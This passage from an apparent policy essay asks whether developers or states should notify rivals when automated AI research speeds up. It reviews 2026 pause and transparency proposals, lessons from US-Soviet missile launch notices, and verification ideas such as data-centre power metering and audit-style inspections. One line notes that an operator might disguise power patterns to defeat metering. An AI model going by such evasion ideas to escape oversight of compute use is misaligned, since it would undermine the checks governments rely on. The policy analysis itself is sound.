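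The risk of theft is a good reason to fix security before telling a rival, but not a reason to keep the rival uninformed forever. At double speed, a month's delay to secure the weights is equivalent to two months of progress at the old pace. That delay seems acceptable if the alternative is to advertise a model that hackers can steal. Allies could hear sooner, though each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

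### Do the 2026 proposals require it?

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI. It expected to slow down too if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. It said a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Someone would have to tell the others that the trigger had been reached, but Anthropic did not propose a duty to give this notice or say whether a company or a government should give it.

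The idea of a pause met a lot of scepticism. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that no treaty obliges anyone to slow down, and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of it. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. These are serious objections to a pause, but a notice requires much less, since a country can send one and keep working.

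The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July with 1,324 signatures, by Willison's count. It asks the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing automated research, but proposes no duty to notify anyone. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz sees that as a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether to slow down yet.

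Some signatories were more specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness at home about internal deployment and the pace of progress, but warned that this would not be enough to stop an international race. His colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Starting with two countries would also suit a notice, since fewer people could leak it.

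OpenAI later went beyond the letter. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that the company would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI supports narrower notices in that statement, which would go to organisations whose systems its models had broken into, and to US authorities after other serious incidents.

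*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026, comes closest to a notice between states. The statement listed 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. It calls on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

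The word "capability" matters because a doubled pace of research could count as a threshold even without an accident. But an institution can't convene anyone until it knows that a developer has crossed the threshold, and the statement does not specify who would tell it. The statement only asks states to explore the idea, and the leaders of the United States, China and Britain were not on the published list. In response, Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for investment in verification hardware that could support a later deal between Washington and Beijing. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that a Finnish minister said a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call.

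The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration of 9 November, stresses transparency, incident reporting and verification. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but a French safety group said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Faster incident reporting would be useful after an accident, but the hypothetical developer has not had one.

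Burnham proposed his "Manchester Compact" on 30 November and hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under one of its four guardrails, developers would share what they know of the dangers with governments and the public, and would report incidents promptly. The announcement doesn't say which governments would be told, how soon, or whether one would have to inform another, though the plural "governments" could generously be read to include other states.

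The compact does have one advantage over the September statement, because the United States and China are both G20 members. Before the group's next meeting, in Miami, the UK institute is due to publish details of new international standards, which could define a threshold and name a recipient. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Until it has that law, Britain would be asking other countries for openness that it doesn't legally require of Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

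### What missile notices can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through centres that both countries staff around the clock. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

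That durability is encouraging, because much of the rest of arms control has done badly. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify complex agreements, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019, as the Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes. A promise to send a short message may survive bad relations between governments better than a promise to give up weapons.

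Several features of missile launch notices would carry over to automated AI research. A launch notice is brief and leaves out the missile's design. The sender doesn't ask for permission or admit wrongdoing, and both sides send notices often enough that receiving one is routine. A similar message about AI might state that a developer had crossed an agreed threshold, the date the government learned of it, and whether the developer had slowed down. It would not need to name the model or describe the method.

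The message also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the warning did not reach the radar crews who saw the rocket rise, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. A notice about AI research could fail in the same way if it reached a science ministry but not the defence staff.

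Other features of missile launch notices do not carry over to AI research, mainly because outsiders can observe so little of it. Satellites and radar can detect a launch within minutes, so each side can check the other's notices and will notice if one is missing. A doubling in the pace of research produces no such visible signs, and it may not even have a clear date, since the developer can take months to notice it. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Research by agents on computers that are already running would be even harder to detect.

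A launch notice also reassures a rival by identifying the missile as a test, not an attack. A notice that the pace of AI research had doubled would confirm the rival's fears. And governments launch their own missiles, but they depend on a private company to tell them how its research is going.

IFP suggests some ways to create a trace, such as metering a data centre's power supply. This could help to distinguish training a model from running one, because training tends to draw more power, with large coordinated peaks. It is unclear whether it would still work if an operator disguised the pattern. Either way, it would be a weak test of automated research, because agents that design experiments and agents that answer customers' questions both involve running a model, so their power readings might look much the same.

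Inspectors could learn more by re-running a random sample of a data centre's work to check that it matched what the operator had declared. IFP compares this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without checking every receipt. The United States and China would first have to agree on what to declare, and then let inspectors from the other side or a third party near their most valuable computers. Until they do, each would have to rely mostly on trust and its own spies to judge a notice from the other.
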